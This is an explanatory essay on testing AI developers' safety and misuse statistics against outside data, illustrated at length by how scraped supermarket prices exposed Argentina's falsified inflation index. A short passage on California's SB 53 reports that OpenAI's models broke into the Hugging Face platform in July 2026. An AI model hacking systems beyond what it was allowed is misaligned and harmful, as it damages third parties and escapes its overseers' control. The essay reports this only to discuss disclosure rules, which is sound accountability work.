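# Checking AI developers' safety and misuse figures against independent data

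## What AI developers publish about safety and misuse, and what an outside check needs

AI developers, the companies that build and run AI models, publish numbers about the safety of their own systems. They report how many accounts they have banned, how often conversations turn harmful and how well their safeguards perform in tests. Regulators, journalists and researchers use these numbers because they have no better data, since hardly anyone outside the company can see what people type into a chatbot.

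A reported figure is a number that a developer publishes about the safety, misuse or use of its own system. Outside data are data that the developer did not collect, select or approve. Economists made a similar comparison between 2007 and 2015, when they used prices from supermarket websites to show that Argentina's official inflation statistics were false. Anyone could read those prices, but most chatbot conversations leave no public trace, so outsiders have to work with the fragments they can get.

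### Four kinds of reported figure

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or outputs that have a given property in a given period. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published a prevalence figure for what its researchers call disempowerment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that a chat could lead the user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways they would later regret. Anthropic estimates that the most common severe form, the potential for a distorted view of reality, occurred in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations during one week of December 2025.

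Enforcement counts record what a developer did about the misuse it noticed. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). It also sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material.

Changes in the number of bans may not reflect changes in misuse. Anthropic counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025, before the count rose to 11.4 million. The rise could reflect more misuse or more users, and Anthropic does not give the total number of accounts, which is needed to calculate a ban rate. The scope of the count also widened. In mid-2025 Anthropic described bans for breaches of its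 usage policy, but a year later the description also included breaches of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions. The total can therefore include people who signed up from a country Anthropic does not serve as well as people who committed fraud.

A safeguard test score is the share of test cases in which a model or a filter behaves as the developer wants. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tests its models this way on conversations that touch on psychosis, suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot. It writes guides that describe ideal and undesired replies, and uses them to track a model's performance before and after release. The developer writes the test and sets its difficulty, so the same model can score well on one version and badly on another. The score also doesn't measure how often such conversations occur.

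Developers also publish accounts of single incidents. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about eleven months, and it downgraded one of its own verdicts from February, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. (A classifier is a program, often an AI model, that sorts conversations or images into categories.) To its credit, Anthropic found this gap itself and volunteered it, and an outsider would have had little chance of finding it. But readers can't tell from such an account how typical the incident is. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than they have described in public.

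### From raw traffic to a published number

Of these figures, prevalence goes through the most processing steps before publication. OpenAI documents these steps in some detail for Signals, its ongoing statistics on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI designed Signals to measure ordinary use, not misuse. But a figure for fraud or self-harm would have to go through much the same steps, so their effect on such a figure is worth examining.

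A developer first chooses which products its published data will cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages in Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts up to September 2026. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI warns that it probably understates business and technical use. It could also miss requests for help with malware, since people might well make them in Codex.

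For the release that ran to December 2025, OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* lists the exclusions: people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, people who gave an age under 18, deleted conversations, and all content from accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. These exclusions are defensible on privacy grounds, but the last would seriously distort a misuse figure. It would remove the people OpenAI had caught from the sample, so stricter enforcement would lower the measured prevalence whether or not the harm itself had fallen.

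The way a developer samples conversations affects the shares it reports. OpenAI drew a random sample of 100,000 conversations a month, 1.8 million in all, and gave every message the same chance of selection. In an earlier paper, its researchers sampled conversations and then took one message from each. OpenAI notes that the two methods give somewhat different shares. A chat of 200 messages has 200 chances of selection when every message counts equally, but only one under the earlier method. Counting messages equally therefore gives a larger share to harms that build up in long, obsessive chats and a smaller share to one-line requests, such as a request for a forged invoice.

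No researcher reads the messages. A program removes personal details, and then GPT-5 mini assigns each message one of a fixed set of labels, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Each message is cut off at 5,000 characters. OpenAI compared the model's labels with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share for research. This test is sensible, but it measures accuracy for WildChat's users, who may write differently from ChatGPT's users. When a harm is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false-alarm rate is low.

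The choice of what to count can matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's 1 in 1,300 refers to severe cases. The Decoder reported that milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations, so moving the cut-off changes the headline figure about twentyfold for the same conversations. Sharma and colleagues also rated mainly the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do. Privacy restrictions limited them to single chats, so a delusion that grew over forty separate conversations could look like forty mild cases.

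The last step is to release the totals. OpenAI uses differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to the totals so that nobody can work back from them to one person's messages. The noise could matter for a harm with a few dozen cases, though it hardly matters for a topic as common as help with writing. The developer also decides which totals to release.

A developer could lower its published misuse figure without falsifying any data by excluding banned accounts, leaving out its coding tool and counting only severe cases. An honest developer might make the same choices to protect privacy, save effort and avoid false alarms, and it would publish the same number. A reader who has only that number cannot tell whether the developer intended to make it low.

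### A small invented example

Suppose a chatbot handles one million conversations a month, and its developer reports that 1,000 of them, or 1 in 1,000, are fraud attempts. A researcher gathers 2,000 conversations that users have posted publicly and finds ten fraud attempts, or 1 in 200. If that rate held for all the chatbot's conversations, the developer's figure would leave out four-fifths of the fraud attempts.

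Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. At the developer's rate, the researcher should have found about two cases, and would find ten or more by chance only about once in 20,000 tries.

A harm rate is a count of harms divided by a denominator, which is the total number of uses, users or outputs. Here the developer divides by a million conversations and the researcher by 2,000. If 50 people among 200,000 users produced the 1,000 fraudulent conversations, the developer could also truthfully report that 1 user in 4,000 attempted fraud. People sometimes take the denominator from another source. The Decoder's article on the Claude study includes an estimate of about 76,000 affected conversations a day, which applies rates measured on Claude to the traffic of ChatGPT, a different product with different users.

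Coverage is the share of all use that a data source includes. The researcher's coverage is 0.2%. A random sample of that size would be good enough, but these 2,000 conversations are ones people chose to post because they were funny or shocking, such as a chatbot helping with a scam. The resulting error is called selection bias, and it occurs when the cases in a sample differ systematically from those left out. Here it pushes the researcher's figure up, though it could also push it down, since few fraudsters publish their own chats. Collecting 20,000 posted conversations instead of 2,000 would make the researcher more confident in the figure without correcting the bias.

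The researcher can test the outside measure on a control case, where there is good reason to trust the reported figure. Suppose auditors have checked the logs of a second, similar chatbot and confirmed a fraud rate of 1 in 1,000. The researcher then collects posted conversations from that chatbot in the same way. If 1 in 200 of those are also fraud, the method inflates the rate fivefold, and the first developer's figure may be correct. If the result is 1 in 1,000, the first developer needs to explain the discrepancy in its own case. This test assumes that users of both chatbots post conversations for similar reasons, which is usually its weak point.

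Even a biased sample can give evidence of whether a rate is rising or falling. If fraud among posted conversations climbs from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 over a year while the developer's figure stays flat, the researcher has reason to doubt the reported trend, provided that people's posting habits have not changed. A check can confirm a figure's level (how large it is) and refute its trend (how it changes over time), or the reverse. Studies sometimes measure the two on different data. Sharma and colleagues measured the level of disempowerment potential on a week of general traffic, but they measured its trend from late 2024 to late 2025 on chats that users had rated. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated chats, though the paper cautions that a change in who gives feedback might explain the increase.

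### Four questions about independence

A figure can be independent in some respects and not in others, so it is better to ask separately who collects the data, who holds them, who defines the categories and who can stop publication.

The disempowerment study has authors from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. However, the conversations came from Anthropic's servers, and the team analysed them with Clio, Anthropic's own privacy-preserving tool. Outside co-authors can improve definitions and challenge interpretations, but they are poorly placed to notice if data is missing.

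For Signals, OpenAI collects and holds the messages and decides what to release. The most detailed categories, however, come from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, and an open licence lets anyone reuse the totals. Outsiders can therefore redo the arithmetic, but they cannot redo the classification without the messages. A second organisation receives every report of child abuse material, so outsiders need not rely on the developer for the count, although what gets sent still depends on the developer's detectors.

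Developers' power to stop publication probably deserves more attention than it gets. If developers can block outside teams' findings, the published studies are a biased sample, even if each team was careful. But more independent data usually covers less use. A developer's logs cover nearly all the use of its own service, while outside data covers very little, so the least independent figure available may also be the most accurate.

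### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

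Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state will produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of these reports each year. The statute doesn't require a prevalence figure or a count of bans, so a developer could comply in full without ever releasing a number on how people misuse its models.

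The threshold for reporting an incident is also high, because most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, California said the event did not meet that threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. It then asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

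Observers disagree on whether SB 53 lets anyone check what developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a design that trusts companies to manage risk and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI's view seems more accurate for reported figures, because the state mostly receives summaries written by the developers.

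California has since passed two laws on auditing (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-credentialed auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo audits. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, due in mid-November.

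New York and Illinois have similar laws, which require developers to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents, according to KPMG (2026). A federal proposal, the Great American AI Act, would go further and require independent third-party assessment, while the European Union relies on the manufacturer's own declaration, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center notes.

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, they send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk.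 While the Act was still a draft, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that none of its dozen or so transparency measures for such models dealt with how people use them. They wanted developers to define each category of harm, explain how they detect it and report how often it occurs, and argued that a small sample of conversations would be enough for this.

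Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes somewhat nearer to that. It governs online platforms and search engines, and it requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, enforcement and complaints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the Claude.ai features within the Act's scope.

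## Argentina, 2007–2015: scraped supermarket prices against official inflation

Transparency laws leave the raw data with the developer, so an outsider who doubts a reported figure needs another way to recompute it. In Argentina, outsiders could recompute inflation from the prices on supermarket websites, which the government could not hide while it falsified the official figures for almost nine years.

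A consumer price index tracks the cost of what households buy. Price collectors visit shops every month, and statisticians weight each category by its share of household spending, so that bread counts for more than light bulbs. The inflation rate is the percentage change in the index. Argentina's index comes from the national statistics institute, INDEC, which economists respected until 2007.

### The takeover of INDEC

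Annual inflation reached 12.3% in 2005, and in 2006 the government responded with price controls and boycotts of some retailers. It also put pressure on INDEC. According to *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016), officials wanted INDEC to give less weight to items whose prices were rising fastest, and to use a good's controlled price even when the shop had none in stock. Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of interior commerce, tried to get individual price records that the law keeps confidential.

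In January 2007 Moreno's assistant, Beatriz Paglieri, arrived at INDEC. Within weeks the government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician who ran the price index, and gave Paglieri her job. Official monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC stopped publishing several of its detailed series and announced that it was changing its methods, but never disclosed the changes. Its employees told the public what had happened and began monthly protests.

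People doubted the official inflation figures even without scraped price data. Local economists were soon tracking small baskets of goods and reporting much higher inflation, but the government dismissed their samples as small and unrepresentative. That objection was self-serving, but it had some merit. The critics lacked a large, consistent measurement of how far the official figure was off.

### How the scraping worked

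Alberto Cavallo measured inflation from online supermarket prices in *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), which began as part of his doctoral dissertation at Harvard. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, a program visited the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain and copied the price of everything on sale, a method called web scraping. The code of a web page marks each piece of information with tags, which stay the same when the price between them changes, so the program could use them to find the price again the next day.

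The Argentine chain had 28% of the market, and Cavallo collected about 11,560 prices a day from it. Its goods belonged to categories that made up 48.51% of the official index by weight. He collected prices in the same way from one large supermarket in each of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. From March 2008, he published daily indexes for Argentina on a website called Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation").

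The calculation has three steps. First, within each category, take the ratio of today's price to yesterday's for every product, and average the ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n ratios together and takes the nth root:

R = (ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ)^(1/n)

Second, multiply yesterday's index for that category by R. Third, average the category indexes, using the official weights:

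S = (w₁ × I₁ + w₂ × I₂ + …) / W

Here I is a category's index, w is its weight in the consumer price index, and W is the sum of the weights of the categories included.

An invented shop sells two kinds of milk, at 4.00 and 5.00 pesos, and one loaf of bread at 10.00. Both category indexes start at 100. On the first day the cheaper milk rises to 4.40, a ratio of 1.10, and the other milk's price does not change, a ratio of 1.00. The geometric mean of the two ratios is the square root of 1.10, or 1.0488, so the milk index rises to 104.88. Bread rises to 10.20, and its index to 102. Argentina's official weights were 1.27 for milk and 2.50 for bread, so the shop's overall index is (1.27 × 104.88 + 2.50 × 102) / 3.77 = 102.97, a rise of just under 3%.

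On the second day, the more expensive milk rises to 5.50 and nothing else changes. The milk index rises by a factor of 1.0488 again, to 110.00, as it should, since both milks now cost 10% more than at the start. The shop's index rises to 104.69.

If the shop adds a luxury milk at 8.00 pesos, the milk doesn't affect the index until its own price changes. Discontinued products drop out of the index. A simple average of shelf prices, by contrast, would jump every time the shop added something expensive, and a supermarket's range changes constantly. Cavallo calculated annual inflation by comparing the index's average over the last 30 days with its average over the same 30 days a year earlier.

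### The control cases

A gap between scraped and official inflation in Argentina would prove little by itself, because online prices might rise faster than shop prices, or a single supermarket might not represent the whole country. So Cavallo first tested the method on four other countries, treating their official figures as sound.

In Chile, the online index rose by an average of 3.00% a year and the comparable official index by 3.19%. The averages were also fairly close in the other three countries besides Argentina. The table gives Cavallo's figures for average annual inflation in all five countries, in per cent. The last column shows how closely the online and official annual rates moved together, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all.

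| Country | Online index | Official, same categories | Official, whole index | Correlation of annual rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00 | 3.19 | 2.44 | 0.97 |
| Colombia | 4.88 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 0.89 |
| Brazil | 4.72 | 5.91 | 5.28 | 0.09 |
| Venezuela | 27.43 | 29.38 | 27.37 | −0.08 |
| Argentina | 20.14 | 8.38 | 8.53 | 0.84 |

Among the four control countries, the largest gap between average online and official inflation was about two percentage points, in Venezuela. Cavallo calls the averages nearly identical, which overstates the match in Colombia, where the online rate was almost a third higher than the official one, and in Brazil, where it was a fifth lower.

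The movements over time matched less well. Online and official rates rose and fell together in Chile and Colombia, but not in Brazil and Venezuela. Cavallo attributes this to how representative each supermarket was. The Chilean chain had 27% of the market and delivered in Santiago, which made up 55% of the national index. The Brazilian chain had 15% and delivered in Rio de Janeiro, which made up 17.3%. In Venezuela, the government owned some of the supermarkets in the official sample, and these may have raised their prices later than private shops. The controls therefore give good support for using one supermarket's prices to measure average inflation over several years, but much weaker support for using them to track changes in the inflation rate.

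### Why Cavallo did not use the whole price index

To match the supermarket data, Cavallo built an official figure from INDEC's published indexes for food and drink and for household products. An overall price index also covers things supermarkets don't sell, such as haircuts, bus rides and rent. If food prices had soared in Argentina while rents stood still, an honest overall index would have shown less inflation than supermarket prices did, and a critic comparing the two would have wrongly accused INDEC of lying.

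This precaution hardly changes the result for Argentina, where the whole official index gives 8.53% instead of 8.38%. It does change how closely the online and official figures match in the control countries. *Real-Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021), a set of lecture slides, uses the whole index and shows an exact match for Venezuela, with both figures at 27.4%. That match is partly luck, because the two figures cover different goods. When the same goods are compared, the online index is two points too low.

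### The gap in Argentina, and attempts to explain it away

Argentina's online inflation rate of 20.14% was nearly 12 percentage points above the official 8.38%, a gap six times as large as the largest in the control countries. Between October 2007 and March 2011, the online index more than doubled, while the official one grew by 35%. The official figures should have been easy to match because the chain was the market leader, its customers had a broad range of incomes, and its prices came from Buenos Aires, the only place where INDEC collected prices for its index.

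Cavallo had compared a small sample of goods in this chain and found similar inflation online and in the shops in January 2009. If a difference between online and shop prices explained the whole gap between scraped and official inflation, the chain's online customers would by 2011 have been paying about 50% more than customers in its shops, and presumably someone would have noticed. *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) describes a later, much larger test, in which more than 370 freelance workers scanned barcodes in the shops of 56 large retailers in ten countries while software collected the same products' prices online. For over 24,000 products, about 72% of the prices were identical.

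Cavallo also found inflation far above the official rate at a second Argentine retailer, a small online-only shop aimed at richer customers. Its website gave no categories, so he used an unweighted average, as in Venezuela. Two shops this different are unlikely to share a quirk large enough to explain the gap.

Even if INDEC's staff had recorded mainly goods under price control, they could not have arrived at the official figure. The supermarket's website labelled these goods, which let the program identify 597 products that had been under control at some point. Their prices fluctuated more than the rest, because each control lasted only a few weeks and the supermarket raised prices quickly once it ended. Over the whole period, though, they rose about as fast as other prices.

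Differences in method might still have explained the gap between the two indexes, because Cavallo's included every product in the shop and changed as the range changed, whereas INDEC priced a fixed list. To test this, Cavallo priced the basic food basket that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty. INDEC had published the basket's exact contents, down to 6,060 grams of bread and 60 grams of coffee, so Cavallo could match all 45 items. By March 2011 the basket's cost had risen by 91% at online prices and by 31% in INDEC's figures. Because the goods and quantities were fixed in advance, differences in method could not account for a gap of that size.

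Cavallo deliberately biased the last test against his own conclusion. Within each narrow group of products, such as olive oil, he kept only the item whose price had risen least over the period. Choosing these items in advance would have required knowing future prices. Even so, their annual inflation was often twice the official rate.

Cavallo and colleagues also plot several unofficial indexes compiled by others, including one based on the price statistics of nine provinces and one from a think tank that Bevacqua led after losing the INDEC job. On average, these indexes showed inflation about ten percentage points above the official rate. They were not fully independent, though. Bevacqua's index used data from a private consulting firm for part of the period, and that firm may have been PriceStats, the company that grew out of Cavallo's project.

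INDEC's other statistics also showed that it was understating inflation. In Argentina, the GDP deflator, a price measure economists use to strip inflation out of national output, moved closely with the consumer price index from 1994 to 2006 but rose much faster from 2007. The government could hardly have used a deflator as low as official consumer inflation, because output would then have appeared to grow by more than 10% a year for several years. By December 2012 INDEC was publishing consumer inflation of about 10% alongside a rise in the deflator of about 20%.

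The false index also distorted the poverty statistics. Using online prices for the food basket, Cavallo estimated extreme poverty at 6.69% of the population, compared with the official 2.5%, and poverty at 25.9%, compared with the official 9.9%.

### The trend matched and the level did not

Surprisingly, Argentina's official and online inflation rates were the furthest apart in level but among the closest in movement (last column of the table). Both rates fell in early 2009, when the economy was in recession, rose in early 2010 and fell slightly in early 2011. Month by month, the two series were more closely correlated in Argentina than in any control country.

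A bad sample is an unlikely explanation for this, because an unrepresentative supermarket's short-term price movements would probably go wrong first, as they did in Brazil. It is also unlikely that officials invented a number each month, because invented numbers would not follow shop prices. The pattern suggests that somebody was measuring inflation properly and then reducing the result.

Cavallo tested this by building an index that grew each day by only a third of the inflation observed online, and it followed the official index closely. The fraction is approximate, though. Regressing the official annual rate on the online one gives a coefficient of 0.36. INDEC's average of 8.38% is 0.42 of the online average of 20.14%, whereas a third would be 6.7%.

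INDEC's false figures had a correlation of 0.84 with the scraped data, so they would have passed a check of the trend alone, and they still carried some information. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues surveyed 3,138 Argentines online. They gave most respondents an inflation figure from either an official or an unofficial source, gave a control group none, and then asked everyone what inflation was. People reacted to an official figure of 10% much as they did to an unofficial figure of 20%, because they had learned roughly how large the bias was and corrected for it. This correction works only while the bias is stable and people have another figure to measure it against.

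### What the prices could not show

The categories Cavallo could not scrape made up just over half of the official index by weight. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, note that rents, medical treatment and education are hard to find online. Yet some of the earliest accusations concerned services, which supermarket prices could not check. Luciano Belforte, an INDEC official, said in 2007 that the new management had paid special attention to tourism and private health plans, as reported in La Nación's *Precios*. Critics quoted by La Nación complained that INDEC had counted a 2% rise for health plans, which applied only to members who accepted a co-payment, while those who kept their existing cover faced a 20% rise.

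Cavallo also could not tell from the scraped prices how officials altered the figures. He guessed that they changed the final totals, since many employees handle the individual prices but only a few see the totals before publication. Evidence from inside INDEC suggests that officials intervened earlier in the calculation. In *Alegato Causa N° 5197/2007*, the closing argument in a criminal case against Moreno and others, the prosecutors Luciani and Ipohorski Lenkiewicz (2024) alleged that patches and caps on prices had been added to INDEC's software. They also listed INDEC's running estimates for January 2007, which dropped from 2.1% in the third week to 1.5% when Paglieri arrived, and ended at 1.1% after Bevacqua and another senior statistician were removed. *La intervención del INDEC* also describes changes to the inputs of the index during the first half of 2007.

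Both accounts could be true, because Cavallo's prices begin only in October 2007 and the methods may have changed by then. But one of Cavallo's findings fits caps better than dividing inflation by three. In March 2008 farmers blocked the roads in protest at an export tax, and food became scarce. The online price of the basic food basket rose sharply for a few weeks, while INDEC's price barely changed. If officials had only divided inflation by three, INDEC's price should have shown a third of that spike.

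The courts have only partly settled who was responsible. In May 2025 an appeals court upheld Moreno's conviction for abuse of authority and the destruction of public records, with a three-year suspended sentence, according to Cholila Online (2025). The Supreme Court could still review the case. The appeal judges rejected the prosecutors' request to add a conviction for falsifying public documents, La Voz reported, and the abuse they found proven ran from Easter 2006 to January 2007. Moreno said in a television interview, covered in La Nación's *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel*, that the courts had found him innocent of manipulating data. In a separate suit by a holder of inflation-linked bonds, an appeals court upheld INDEC's measurements, according to El Cronista. That ruling is very hard to defend on economic grounds. None of these judgments establishes how INDEC produced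 its figure in, say, June 2010.

The government's motive is also a matter of guesswork. Lower official inflation cut the payments on inflation-linked bonds and let the government underestimate tax revenue in the budget, and so share less of it with the provinces. Cavallo thought these gains were too small to explain the policy, given the damage it did. He thought it more likely that the government wanted to hide a rise in inflation that it believed was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie.

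### Fines, threats and censure

In February 2011 Moreno asked private consultants for the methods behind their inflation estimates, and most refused. The government fined some of them 500,000 pesos each in March. A judge threw out the fines in May, but in September consultants received letters threatening criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. According to Cavallo, most stopped. Provinces that still published honest figures depended on money from the central government, and seven of them announced that they would stop publishing.

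Some opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, avoided the threats by publishing a monthly average of the private estimates under their own names. Cavallo's project had a simpler protection because its computers could collect Argentine prices from abroad. In February 2012 *The Economist* replaced INDEC's figures with those of PriceStats. Researchers who scrape the output of AI systems, such as the images Grok posts publicly, can also face pressure.

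The International Monetary Fund, which requires its members to supply accurate data, took longer to act. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina over its figures for prices and output. According to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*, the IMF had never censured a member before, and the next steps could have led to Argentina losing its voting rights. In December 2013 the IMF set a timetable that called for a new national price index by the end of March 2014, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*.

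Argentina introduced a new official consumer price index in January 2014. Its monthly inflation rates were close to the unofficial ones for a few months, then diverged from them again. Anyone who compared the two only during those months would have concluded that the official figures had been fixed.

### The repair

The manipulation ended only when the opposition won the presidency. In December 2015 INDEC's new director compared the institute to scorched earth and suspended the price index. To cover the months without an official figure, Cavallo and Bertolotto published a continuous series that used INDEC's data up to 2006, a provincial index for most of 2007, and online prices from then on.

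The repair provided another control case, perhaps the best one, because the country stayed the same and only the honesty of official reporting changed. A separate team had been scraping prices in Bahía Blanca since September 2014, and a local research centre had long measured inflation by sending people to shops. *Measuring inflation in Argentina*, by Ramírez Muñoz de Toro, Uriarte and colleagues, reports that both local measures ran above INDEC's before the repair and close to it after April 2016. If online prices had exaggerated Argentine inflation, the gap should have persisted. Cavallo's slides show the same convergence nationally, up to 2019.

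### Online prices and honest official figures

Where official figures are honest, their differences from a scraped index show how far the scraped index can be trusted. In the United States the online index has stayed close to the official one overall, but Cavallo and Rigobon found that it missed some of the inflation in medical care, which is mostly services with no online price. Their index followed the official figures less closely in Japan, Brazil and South Africa than in Britain or Germany. They found no sign that Chinese officials were understating inflation, but they could compare only parts of the index because China does not publish its weights.

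Online and official price indexes can also differ because of timing. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, US online prices began to fall within a day, but the official index took more than two months to show the full drop. A gap in a single month is therefore weak evidence that either index is wrong.

Argentina's index was disputed again in February 2026. INDEC was about to replace its 2004 weights with ones based on household spending in 2017–18, which gave more importance to utilities and rent and less to food (Buenos Aires Times, 2026). The institute's head resigned, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the change until inflation had come down further, while insisting that the new weights would make virtually no difference (MercoPress, 2026). In the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), statisticians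 accused the government of interfering again, and an INDEC insider spoke of déjà vu in the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*.

Cavallo's method would not have settled this argument. Scraping collects prices but not the quantities people buy, so a scraped index has to use the official weights. If those weights were outdated, the index would reproduce the fault that the critics complained of. Supermarkets also don't sell the disputed categories, utilities and rent. The critics need an independent survey of household spending.

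Conditions for outside checks have nonetheless improved. In 2025 and 2026 Argentina's private forecasters have published openly, and newspapers print their estimates before the official number comes out. In late November 2026 the consultancy LCG reported that food prices had risen by 0.1% in a week, and most consultancies expected monthly inflation of about 1.8%, according to La Nueva's *La inflación daría un respiro en noviembre* (2026). The official rate for October, 2.2%, was above market forecasts, according to Diario Jornada's *La inflación de octubre fue de 2,2%* (2026). Between 2007 and 2015 the official number was almost always lower than independent estimates, except for a few months in 2014. One official rate above forecasts is weak evidence of INDEC's honesty, because forecasts are not measurements, but a government that was understating inflation would be unlikely to publish a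 rate higher than the market expected.

### What made the check work

Several conditions came together in Argentina, and each can be looked for in other cases.

1. The raw material was public, and the government could not cut it off. Cavallo needed neither INDEC's permission nor its data.
2. The outside data and the official figure measured the same thing. This was possible only because INDEC published its categories, its weights and separate indexes for food and household goods. If an AI developer publishes a single total with no breakdown, outsiders may have nothing to match it against.
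3. The method had been right, or nearly right, in places where the official figure deserved trust.
4. The gap was far larger than the method's usual error. Had INDEC understated inflation by two points a year instead of twelve, Cavallo could not have told this apart from the ordinary mismatch seen in Venezuela.
5. The data were rich enough to test innocent explanations one at a time. A critic with a single price average could not have separated out the controlled goods or rebuilt the food basket.
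6. Somebody started collecting early and did not stop. Shops don't post last year's prices, and nobody can now scrape the first nine months of INDEC's manipulation. The brief recovery of the official index in 2014 also shows why the collection has to continue after a figure appears to be fixed.
7. The results came out despite the threats, because some of the people publishing them were beyond the government's reach.

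## Reports on chatbot use, compared with donated and publicly shared conversations

Some chatbot users share their conversations publicly, and others give researchers their chat histories in return for money or free access to a model. Researchers have gathered several million conversations in these ways, enough to compare with what Anthropic and OpenAI report about how people use their products.

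Those reports are mainly about economics, but they matter for safety because a reader might use them to learn how much chatbot use is sexual, abusive or emotional, and might find a low or missing figure reassuring.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's Economic Index is a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. It began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which matched conversations to the job tasks listed in O*NET. For instance, a request to reconcile two spreadsheets might count towards an accountant's tasks. The paper acknowledges that usage data cannot show what people do with Claude's answers, and that O*NET's fixed list leaves out new kinds of work that AI creates.

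The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that a later edition used one million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans, all from 4–11 August 2025, and one million transcripts from Anthropic's API, which programmers use to connect their own software to Claude. A single week may not represent the whole year. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT conversations that Americans shared with researchers, found that questions about schoolwork fall in the summer and rise in late August. If Claude's users follow the same pattern, Anthropic took its sample shortly before the start of term, when schoolwork questions had not yet risen.

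OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, covers both personal and work use. OpenAI had GPT-5 mini sort about one million conversations, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026). Like Signals, the study excluded minors, banned accounts and users who had opted out of training. It also excluded logged-out users. Search Engine Journal reported that the study found non-work use rose from 53% of messages in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. It also reported that 4.2% of messages concerned programming and 1.9% concerned relationships or personal reflection.

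The developers' reports are hard to check against one another because they use different categories. Anthropic reports individual O*NET tasks, while OpenAI groups its results into much broader types of activity and adds categories of its own. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers of 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot, the company's search chatbot, uses a level of detail between the two. The products also attract different customers. If programming turned out to be more common on Claude than on ChatGPT, the most likely explanation would be that programmers prefer Claude.

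A developer's own figures can also change from one release to the next. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's Signals data put information-seeking at about one in five consumer messages, roughly level with writing, but showed a smaller rise over time than earlier data had. An outsider checking that trend would need to say which release they checked.

### The AI Observatory

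In August 2026, researchers launched the AI Observatory, a public platform meant to give an independent picture of chatbot use. Its leaders are Anka Reuel, a computer science PhD candidate at Stanford, and Shayne Longpre, a recent PhD graduate of the MIT Media Lab. Reuel told MIT Technology Review that no independent source exists to corroborate AI developers' reports (Guo, *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*).

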